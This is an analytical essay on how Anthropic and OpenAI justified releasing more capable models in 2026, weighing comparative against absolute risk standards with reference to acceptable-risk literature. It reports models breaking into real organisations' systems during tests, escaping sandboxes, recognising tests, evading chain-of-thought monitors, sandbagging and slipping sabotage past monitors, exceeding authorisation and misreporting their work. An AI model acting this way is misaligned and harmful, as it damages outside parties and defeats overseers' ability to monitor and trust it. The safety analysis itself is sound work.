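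### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The incident prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

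These incidents weaken the premise that people would have noticed if something was wrong. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in these tests, and that the company noticed neither this nor the three break-ins until its review. He asks whether it would notice a model pursuing hidden goals. In the worked example, if the developer lowered its estimate of the chance that such goals would have been noticed from 90% to 60%, the probability that the earlier model had hidden goals would rise from 1.1% to 4.3%. That figure does not include any doubt about whether the earlier model's record applies to the new one.

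If a model with a consistent hidden goal acted on it repeatedly, the developer would have many chances to notice, but the value of those chances depends on how independent they are. If people had a 5% chance of noticing each act, independently of the others, they would have a 95% chance of noticing at least one of 60. But if they missed the acts all for one reason, such as a mistaken belief that the tests had no connection to the outside world, the sixtieth act would be hardly easier to notice than the first.

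What the models were trying to do also matters. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR judged that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked. According to the forum post on Anthropic's risk model, the company's position in August was that its models were not misaligned beyond trying to do well at the task in front of them, and that it had seen no evidence of covert misalignment. The post adds that Anthropic published its report before it had reviewed the records of an incident involving Mythos 5 in AISI's cybersecurity testing.

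If these accounts are right, the incidents are poor evidence of the hidden goals that the continuity argument is meant to rule out. They should raise a developer's estimate only to the extent that such goals would make them more likely. If a model that is merely overeager would break into outside systems just as often, the estimate should not change. If hidden goals would make such an incident twice as likely, an estimate of 1.1% should rise to about 2.2%.

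The incidents offer some support for the premise that similarly trained models behave alike, because three of Anthropic's models made the same kind of mistake. The support is limited, since faulty tests had given all three the opportunity. The incidents also suggest that a successor may inherit the willingness to break into real systems as well as the absence of hidden goals.

Whether the models had hidden goals made little difference to the organisations whose systems they entered. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for concentrating on intentional harm. He thinks most of what went wrong at OpenAI was a side effect of the agents pursuing other aims. The continuity argument could be entirely right about a new model's goals and still leave out this risk. An earlier model that pursued its task just as persistently, but lacked the skill to break into anything, would have had a clean record.

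## How developers justified models that crossed new capability levels

In 2026, developers had to make release decisions while these doubts about older models' records were unresolved. Anthropic and OpenAI both explained, in varying detail, how they made those decisions for models with new capabilities. Each justification relied partly on comparison with the predecessor, but usually more on a fixed threshold or a set of safeguards.

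### Two verdicts on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released, meaning it seemed to act as its developers intended more reliably than any earlier one. But Anthropic also rated the risk from the model's misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The first statement is about propensity and the second is about risk. Anthropic estimates this kind of risk from the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. A model can be less likely to attempt harm than its predecessor and still pose more risk if it is better at getting around restrictions, or if staff let it do more work unsupervised. Anthropic reported both changes.

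A new model can attempt dangerous actions on a smaller share of tasks than its predecessor and still succeed at them more often. Suppose an older model attempts something dangerous in 4 of every million tasks, 10% of its attempts succeed, and staff give it a million tasks a month. It then succeeds 0.4 times a month on average. If the new model makes such attempts in only 2 of every million tasks, but 30% of them succeed and staff give it 3 million tasks a month, it succeeds 1.8 times a month on average, or 4.5 times as often.

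Anthropic was also less sure of its evidence. It based the description "best-aligned" on behaviour it had seen, but the rating also had to account for behaviour it might have missed. Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at some of the skills needed to act covertly, and the continuity argument was weaker.

By Anthropic's own account, then, Mythos Preview was riskier than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic's case for using the model relied on an absolute judgement that the risk was "very low", rather than a comparison with Opus 4.6. Anthropic gives an example of the harm that concerns it most, an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, but it does not put a number on "very low".

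Anthropic reached this judgement by examining six routes to harm, such as sabotaging safety research or copying the model to an outside server. It lists 21 factors that reduce the risk across these routes and rates 11 as moderate and 10 as weak. Several weak protections can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. But one factor, that the model is probably not inclined to do such things, is listed for all six routes, and much of the support for it comes from the same assessment of the model's behaviour. If that assessment was wrong, Anthropic's case would be weaker on every route.

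Anthropic also left harm through external use out of the rating, because so few outside organisations could use Mythos Preview. It would have had to consider such harm before releasing the model to everyone.

Anthropic concluded from the two verdicts that if a much more capable model had the same observed propensities as Mythos Preview, it would probably rate that model's risk even higher. To keep risk low, the company would therefore have to improve its safeguards faster than before. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it considered tolerable for Mythos Preview but not for much more capable models.

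Later models in this line improved in at least one relevant test. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

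This is a large improvement on the predecessor, but Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, also more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may come from models recognising the test, and the published rates do not show how much.

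Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as "low". It had already raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, and still released Mythos 5.1 in September. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

### Why Anthropic restricted access

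The misalignment rating does not cover deliberate misuse, which was the main reason for limiting access to Mythos Preview. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Both defenders and attackers can use this skill. Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity.

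Anthropic states that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require this restriction. Under the policy, it assessed risks from known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned models and automated research. It assessed hacking separately. Anthropic described a "striking leap" in hacking ability over earlier models, and this influenced its decision to impose the restriction.

The restriction was cautious, but no published threshold had triggered it, so outsiders could not tell what would have to change before a general release. By June, Anthropic had switched from restricting access to a whole model to restricting particular uses. It released the next model as Fable 5 for general use, with additional safeguards against dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5 for vetted users.

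Critics and supporters disagree about how much credit Anthropic deserves for such decisions. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed reasons to doubt the company's commitment to safety, including that it dropped its promise to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly decisions that included delaying Mythos and filtering biology requests very aggressively. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Such decisions are some evidence of caution, but they are a poor substitute for a rule that outsiders can check.

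### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are clearer. A model reaches the first level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. In April, the second level, CB-2, covered models that could significantly help stronger groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, make novel weapons far more destructive than COVID-19.

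By early 2026, Anthropic had largely stopped arguing that its models lacked the capabilities covered by the CB-1 threshold. In April, it found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed this threshold, but applied the safeguards as if it had. These included filters that check requests in real time, controls on who could bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic cited the reasons in its February *Risk Report* and concluded that the safeguards made the risk from known weapons very low but not negligible. Once the safeguards are in place, it matters less whether a model is just above or below the threshold.

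For CB-2, Anthropic still argued that Mythos Preview was not capable enough. In an uplift trial, biology PhD graduates used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios, and every plan they produced had critical shortcomings. Specialists found that the model was good at combining published knowledge but poor at distinguishing feasible plans from infeasible ones, and that it tended to overcomplicate its designs. However, it was the first model to nearly match leading human experts on a test of modelling and designing biological sequences. Anthropic's argument therefore relied more on the model's poor judgement than on gaps in its knowledge.

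Comparison with the predecessor played a limited role in this verdict. Anthropic described the overall picture as similar to the one in February. But it measured uplift against what people could do with tools available in 2023 and compared the model's output with that of human specialists, and neither baseline changes when Anthropic releases a new model.

The inability argument became harder to make in June 2026, when Anthropic reported in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not reached CB-2. That judgment would have been hard to reconcile with the finding under the threshold's April wording, but Anthropic had revised the threshold in May. To reach it, a model now had to replace the rare specialists whose skills limit the development of novel weapons.

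The revision let Anthropic keep using the inability argument for a model that gave real help to dangerous groups. But Anthropic had explained its interpretation of the threshold in April and said it would probably revise the text, so it did not invent the interpretation to fit Mythos 5.

By September, safety arguments relied more on comparison between models. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, it judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2 as well. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. This is an inability argument supported by a comparison. It is reasonable if the first verdict was right and the specialists tested the same weaknesses in both models, but the second verdict is subject to the uncertainty in the first as well as any uncertainty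 in the comparison.

Modest capability increases from one model to the next can add up. In tests in November, teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on two substitute tasks, one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2.

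Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with this decision but asks what result would have led to the opposite one. He doubts that a series of incremental assessments would reveal in advance when a model had overcome the weaknesses that still hold it back. A published minimum score for feasibility would answer only part of his criticism, since someone might find a way of using the model that the tests had not included.

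Anthropic meanwhile strengthened its safeguards but kept the inability argument. It applied the same expanded biological safeguards to Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. If the CB-2 verdict is wrong, these filters should still stop many dangerous requests. But residual risk can differ between models with the same filters. Suppose people make 10,000 dangerous requests a year and the filters miss one in a thousand, so ten requests get answered. If the new model's answers are twice as likely to lead to harm as the old model's, the residual risk doubles.

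One of Anthropic's safeguards sends blocked requests to older models. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers it instead, and blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. As long as the filter works, a user with a dangerous request gets no more help than the older model would give, so a comparative safety claim holds for that request almost by design. The new capability adds risk through requests the filter misses and through vetted users with access to Mythos.

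Filters also block some requests from honest users. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and that its safeguards were just as robust. Both claims can be true if nearly all the requests it stopped blocking were harmless. But once a developer's safety argument relies on safeguards instead of the model's inability to cause harm, changing a filter can affect that argument as much as changing the model.

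### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI made this transition explicitly for hacking. Under its framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach this level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*.

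OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the flaws in this test during training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. Specialists then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

The comparison with Sol could not show whether Astra had reached the Critical level. A rise from 78.5% to 100% shows that a model has improved at exploiting known flaws, but the threshold concerns unknown flaws in protected systems. The specialists' tests were more relevant because they matched the wording of the threshold, and their result did not depend on a comparison with Sol.

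OpenAI released Astra because it believed its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is an absolute claim without a number. The company identified two dangers the safeguards had to address, that someone might use Astra for an attack and that Astra might carry one out without being asked. At launch, OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced security work and planned to give more defenders access later. The general version can help with tasks such as reviewing code for flaws but refuses to write a working attack, even as a demonstration.

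Much of the published evidence for these safeguards was comparative. In tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so Astra complied about a fifth as often. But an attacker can try more than once, and if ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has filters and monitoring outside the model. Even so, a lower rate of compliance doesn't establish a lower risk, because a successful request to Astra could be much more harmful than one to Sol.

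OpenAI also called Astra its most aligned model. It built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra in what seems to be a related test of whether models exceed their authorised scope.

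OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI notes that these results mostly come from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break security rules.

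But the two findings are hard to separate. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, some of the reduction could be because Astra revealed less in that reasoning, not because it misbehaved less. OpenAI could test this by judging both models only by their actions, or by planting known cases of misbehaviour from each model and measuring how many the monitor catches.

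### AISI's comparison of Astra and Sol

AISI got a very different result when it tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed unrequested attacks on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that Astra was more likely to do this than GPT-5.5, and that AISI stressed that no real systems were attacked.

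An attack counts as complete only if the model attempts it and succeeds, so the completion rate depends on both propensity and capability. Astra's higher rate therefore does not necessarily mean that it was more inclined to attack. For example, if each model attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Sol succeeded in about 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, the results would be close to AISI's. Astra might also have attempted fewer attacks than Sol and still completed more.

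AISI's finding still weakens OpenAI's comparison. Astra must have attempted an out-of-scope attack in at least 29.2% of runs, but it made none in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had modelled those tests on one known incident, so a perfect score may be weak evidence of how Astra behaves when it has other opportunities to exceed its scope. Astra may also have recognised some tests more easily than others.

Completed attacks matter more than attempts when comparing risk. Safeguards would have to stop about 78% of Astra's attacks to bring its rate down to the one AISI found for Sol. If Sol's own safeguards also stopped some of its attacks, Astra's would have to stop an even larger share. OpenAI's production monitoring might achieve this, because it can interrupt a model's work when it detects unauthorised activity. AISI's rates describe Astra without the cyber filters, so they do not refute OpenAI's claim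 that the complete set of safeguards was sufficient, but they do show how much that claim depends on safeguards outside the model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's "bar"

OpenAI planned to release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done.

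OpenAI's stated reasons suggest a fixed standard. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain also said the bar is particularly high for models released to users, which implies that it depends on how people will use a model. But Rai also reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. OpenAI could have set the bar at the predecessor's level, which would make the standard a comparison in practice.

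OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. They were also initially less resistant to misuse, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some monitoring of its reasoning.

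GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at one aspect of honest reporting, the area in which GPT-6.1 had failed, and OpenAI released it anyway. If OpenAI had required new models to be no worse than GPT-6 Astra on any measure, GPT-6.2 should have failed too. More likely, OpenAI has a minimum standard that GPT-6.2 met and GPT-6.1 did not, or it weighs several results together. It may also have changed the standard between September and November. OpenAI does not say in its public explanations how much inaccurate reporting is too much, so outsiders can't tell which of these is right.

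Anthropic also accepts some worse safety results. Opus 5.5 was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to respond harmfully to single requests, and in tests without production safeguards it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. Both companies weigh a worse result on a familiar risk or correct it with safeguards, rather than automatically withholding the model.

Jain described a trade-off between persistence and caution in GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was better at continuing when a task became difficult, but, like OpenAI's long-running model in July, it did not always stop where it should have. This failure did not depend on a new dangerous capability. If OpenAI had tested only how often the model finished its work, it could have seen an improvement and missed the failure.

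A separate incident, which did not involve GPT-6.1 Astra, led OpenAI to pause work on its most capable models in September. OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Mowshowitz objects to OpenAI being reassured by GPT-6.2's similar scores. He expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, and models to become harder to keep safe as their abilities grow, so he thinks equal scores would mean that the company was losing ground. GPT-6.2 Astra did give more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, but this does not show that it behaves worse.

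### Automated research in November 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released outside the company that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help develop better AI. OpenAI acknowledged this and justified the release by pointing to stronger monitoring, security and other safeguards. Mowshowitz praises the company for not disputing the threshold, but doubts that the safeguards would be enough in the worst case.

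Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, which includes a doubling of the pace of progress. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could not confidently claim the speedup was below 2 after that report.

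METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability, so Anthropic may be right about the model it released. But when the best estimate is only 5% below a threshold and the upper end of the range is 50% above it, the measurement cannot support a firm conclusion either way. OpenAI avoided this problem by accepting that its model had crossed a threshold. The two thresholds differ, so the different conclusions do not mean that OpenAI's model was more capable.

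HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its protection of the model and its standards for alignment. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident or a specific concern. The delay is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion from Mythos Preview in April that safeguards have to improve faster as models become more capable.

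### The decisions side by side

| Model | New capability or change | Developer's claim | Part played by comparison | Part played by a threshold or safeguards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | More autonomous work and much stronger hacking skills | Best-aligned so far; misalignment risk very low but higher than before | Showed better behaviour but higher risk, and a sharp rise in hacking ability | Absolute rating in words; no policy threshold required the limit on access | Limited release for defensive security |
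| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Significant help to well-resourced groups when safeguards are off | Below CB-2 | Minor | CB-2 threshold revised in May; filters and vetted access | General release as Fable 5, restricted release as Mythos 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Modest change in biology from Mythos 5.1 | At CB-1, below CB-2 | Main support for the CB-2 verdict | Safeguards for CB-1; inability argument for CB-2 | Release with expanded biological safeguards |
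| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected systems | At the Critical level, with sufficient safeguards | Evidence of better refusals and alignment; AISI's test pointed the other way | Critical threshold; refusals, monitoring and restricted access | Release with restricted hacking features |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More persistent, but exceeded its authorisation | Did not meet OpenAI's bar | More deceptive than its predecessor | Apparently a fixed standard, with no published level | Shelved |
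| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High level for AI self-improvement | Alignment mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra | Similar on most tests, worse on some | High threshold; stronger monitoring and security | Release |

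## Whether comparative standards become absolute ones

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI kept comparing new models with old ones, but when a model had a new capability they usually based the release decision on a threshold or on safeguards. They may simply have preferred to argue this way. The collapse argument holds that they had little choice, because a comparative standard turns into an absolute one once a model can do something its predecessor could not. It has four premises:

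1. The predecessor's risk from the new capability is zero.
2. A standard that demanded zero from the new model too would forbid every model with the capability.
3. Anyone who tolerates more than zero must say how much, and so must state a level of risk.
4. A stated level of risk is an absolute standard.

For the risk that comes from the new capability, a comparative standard therefore either forbids the model or becomes absolute. In the earlier notation, a developer who allows a margin δ over the predecessor requires xⱼ − 0 ≤ δ. This simplifies to xⱼ ≤ δ, which has the same form as the absolute claim R(X) ≤ T.

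Premise 1 is true by definition if the capability is strictly new. The standard is hardly easier to meet in borderline cases. If the predecessor could follow the route once in a thousand attempts and caused 0.01 units of harm a year that way, the comparison sets a limit of 0.01 units a year, which nobody chose and almost no capable model could meet.

Premise 2 is slightly too strong, since safeguards that never failed would reduce the new risk to zero. A regulator could also accept the consequence and forbid such models, which would keep the standard comparative. But most regulators and developers want to allow some of these models, so they need a tolerance above zero.

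### Old risks that the developer can still compare

One reply is that the comparative standard only partly becomes an absolute one, because the developer can still compare the risks that both models pose. This reply accepts all four premises but limits the conclusion to the new scenarios. In the worked example, harm from bad medical advice and faulty code fell from 10 units a year to 6, which is an improvement on the predecessor regardless of what the new model can do to computer networks. But the developer usually wants to make a claim about the whole model, and that claim has to cover the risk to networks.

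A stronger version of the reply is an objection to premise 4. If "no less safe" refers to total risk, the new scenario may add up to 4 units of harm, the amount by which harm from the old scenarios has fallen. This is a stated level, but it depends on the predecessor. If the predecessor had caused 14 units of harm a year instead of 10, the limit would have been 8. An absolute limit stays the same whatever other systems do, so this one is still comparative.

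The collapse argument is therefore wrong that this standard becomes an absolute one. But it is right that the developer needs the same estimate of the new scenario's harm as it would need for an absolute limit of 4 units.

The stronger version also assumes that reducing one kind of harm can make up for adding another. Ziosi and colleagues find that most AI developers assess risks one at a time in their frameworks and give little guidance on how to combine them. It is unclear, for instance, whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. If it should, each new scenario needs its own limit on risk, and reducing other risks cannot raise that limit.

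### Borrowing a level that people already accept

A developer might concede that it needs an acceptable level of risk but deny that anyone has to make a new judgement to set one. It could instead borrow the level from risks people already live with. This is also an objection to premise 4, because an earlier decision about another system would justify the level.

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, made the best-known attempt to find such levels in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He argued that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits and harms of technology "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". If so, accident records should show how much risk people will accept for a given benefit. Starr compared death rates with estimated benefits for activities such as mining, driving, flying and using electricity.

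He found that people seemed willing to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose as from those that others imposed on them. The acceptable risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk. People also seemed to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

Starr's first pattern already makes it hard to use the risk level of an AI model's predecessor as a limit for the new model. In the worked example, the predecessor's largest risk, at 6 units a year, fell on people who had chosen to use the model, while the new scenario harms outsiders. If Starr's ratio applied here, the corresponding limit for outsiders would be 0.006 units a year.

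Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's calculations with his own data and got different results. In their best fit for voluntary activities, acceptable risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 instead of 3. For involuntary ones the power was about 6, once they left out natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. Doubling the benefit would multiply the acceptable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and by more than 60 for involuntary ones. The two fitted lines also crossed, so the data did not support a constant ratio of 1,000 between them.

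The results depended heavily on how Starr had estimated benefits. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, based on how much smaller the economy might be without it. Otway and Cohen used the utility industry's output instead and got about $100, but did not claim that either figure was correct. If acceptable risk rises with the third power of benefit, this tenfold difference changes it by a factor of 1,000. Starr's third-power relationship between miners' wages and risks also became roughly linear when Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for the work itself.

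Otway and Cohen also questioned whether accident records reveal preferences at all. The records show how many people died, but not how dangerous people thought an activity was when they took it up. Driving became more common as it became safer, but Americans were also getting richer and could buy more cars. They acknowledged that Starr had included proper caveats and were more worried about readers who treated his formulas as laws.

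Five years later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a broader critique, *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980). It examined three ways of deciding how much risk to accept: professional judgement, formal analysis such as weighing costs against benefits, and "bootstrapping", which uses past or existing risks as the standard for new ones. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1981) developed the critique into a book, *Acceptable Risk*.

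Their main objection to bootstrapping is that people may have put up with a risk without finding it acceptable. They may not have known about it, or may have had no way to avoid it. A standard based on such risks preserves old mistakes and favours whatever arrangements already exist. It also applies to hazards one at a time, so society could accept a long series of new risks, each no larger than an old one, without anyone asking whether the total was tolerable.

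Another objection is especially strong for new capabilities. Trial and error can produce a reasonable balance only if people have had time to make and correct errors. Nobody has had that time with a capability that first appeared last month, and if the harm is a rare disaster, an error may be too damaging to learn from. Starr shared some of this concern, warning that a technology becomes hard to change once a society's economy and institutions depend on it.

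One variant of bootstrapping uses natural exposure as the standard, for example by comparing radiation from a power plant with the natural background. This works for radiation because the background is not zero. For a chemical that does not occur in nature, the background is zero, so the first two premises of the collapse argument apply to a regulator who uses this method.

Defenders of borrowed risk levels can point out that the levels come from decisions people made in real life, which Otway and Cohen recognised as an advantage over answers given in a laboratory. The alternatives also have faults. Experts may have no special insight into which risks other people should bear, and a formal analysis can hide disputed values in its assumptions. Fischhoff and colleagues found none of the three approaches adequate alone. A borrowed level can still be a useful check, since a regulator who plans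 to allow 100 times the risk of a familiar technology should be able to explain why.

Starr relied on inferred levels, but he also made a "pragmatic proposal" for explicit risk criteria for nuclear power plants. Fischhoff included it in a 1994 list of proposals.

An AI developer that uses an earlier model's risk level as the standard for a new one needs to know whether anyone measured that level and whether anyone justified it. Often nobody did either. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos Preview as "very low" without giving a number, so a later developer that adopted the phrase as its standard would not know how much risk it allowed. Customers who kept using an older model showed that they found it worthwhile, but they may have known nothing about its risks, so their use is not evidence that they accepted a particular chance of disaster.

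Borrowing works better when an earlier authority openly set the level for the same type of harm. A railway engineer with a new control system can use Europe's numerical design targets, such as one dangerous failure in a billion hours, without arguing for them again. But those targets are absolute standards, and borrowing them doesn't change that. This reply can explain where a level comes from and sometimes save the work of choosing one, but it does not refute premise 4.

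### Comparison as evidence

A developer can accept all four premises and still have good reasons to compare models. As Buhl and colleagues point out, a comparison can serve as a safety case's objective or as part of the argument that the developer has met it. For example, the objective for a self-driving car may be that it is at least as safe as a human driver. A developer can instead set a fixed limit as the objective and compare its system with another to argue that it has met that limit.

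Anthropic argued in this second way when it placed Opus 5.5 below its threshold for novel weapons, partly because the model differed only modestly from one it had already placed there. The comparison was evidence that Opus 5.5 fell below a fixed threshold. The collapse argument doesn't affect this use of comparison, because the argument's premises concern the standard.

A predecessor can provide evidence about a risk it never posed. To estimate harm from a new hacking skill, a developer might need to know how many people ask for help with attacks, how often its filter misses such requests, and how quickly its staff respond to an alarm. The developer can get all three from the predecessor's records. It then has to measure only how often the new model's help would lead to a successful attack.

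These records are good evidence only for quantities that the new capability does not change. How quickly staff respond to an alarm probably does not depend much on which model set it off, but the number of attackers very likely depends on the model, because more people will try once they hear that the new one succeeds.

### When a ranking is enough

People often judge that one risk is smaller than another without putting a number on either, whereas Premise 3 assumes that anyone who tolerates some risk must say how much. Suppose a predecessor could write convincing fraudulent emails in 50 languages, and the new model can also write them in a 51st, which has far fewer speakers than any of the others. The new scenario affects people the predecessor could not have reached, but if the emails are no more convincing and each victim loses no more, the developer can reasonably rank it below each of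 the other 50 without estimating the losses.

This works because the new scenario is no worse in any respect that matters. The developer can't rank two scenarios this way when one is more frequent and the other more severe. For example, break-ins at hospitals may be much rarer than bad medical advice but do much more harm each time. To decide which is worse overall, the developer must weigh frequency against severity, which requires at least rough numbers.

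Rankings also cannot be added together, so 20 new scenarios that each rank below an accepted one may together be worse than it. A developer can therefore use a ranking for one or two minor additions, but not for a general ability that affects dozens of scenarios.

Even a successful ranking sets a kind of level. "Less harmful than fraud in the least widely spoken of the 50 languages" is a limit defined by an example instead of a number. Premise 3 is true unless a level has to be numerical. Someone must still have decided that the example was acceptable, so the questions about borrowed levels apply here too.

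A developer can instead rank its options, such as withholding the model, releasing it with the new skill restricted, or releasing it in full. Fischhoff and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, people accept options, not risks, because how much risk is acceptable depends on the benefits and on what else is available. If the restricted version gives users nearly all the benefit with much less risk, the developer can prefer it to a full release without knowing either risk precisely.

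A ranking of release options shows which release is better, but it can leave open whether the better one is good enough. Withholding the model always carries the least risk from the new skill, so a ranking by risk alone would always favour withholding it. To choose a restricted version instead, the developer has to judge that its benefits justify its risks.

British nuclear regulation combines a ranking of options with fixed limits. Ziosi and colleagues report that it treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as "unacceptable" and one below one in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, operators normally have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means comparing the available precautions. The acceptable risk can therefore differ between plants, because a precaution that is practicable at one may not be at another. An AI regulator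 could adopt the same structure, but it would have to set the two limits without a predecessor to compare against.

### Absolute thresholds that contain a comparison

Many thresholds that developers call absolute are partly comparative, so the two kinds of standard are less separate than the collapse argument implies. Tests for dangerous biological or hacking skills usually measure how much a model adds to what people can find with an internet search. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to a doubling in the pace of progress, which makes sense only in relation to an earlier pace.

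Raman and colleagues recommend setting limits for intolerable risk roughly where a model causes a "substantial" increase over a suitable base case, to leave a margin before the risk becomes severe. They define "substantial" as more than detectable. On a literal reading, this makes the limit depend on the size of the study as well as on the model. A trial with 40 people may miss an increase that a trial with 4,000 would find easily, so a developer that ran the smaller trial would face a more lenient limit.

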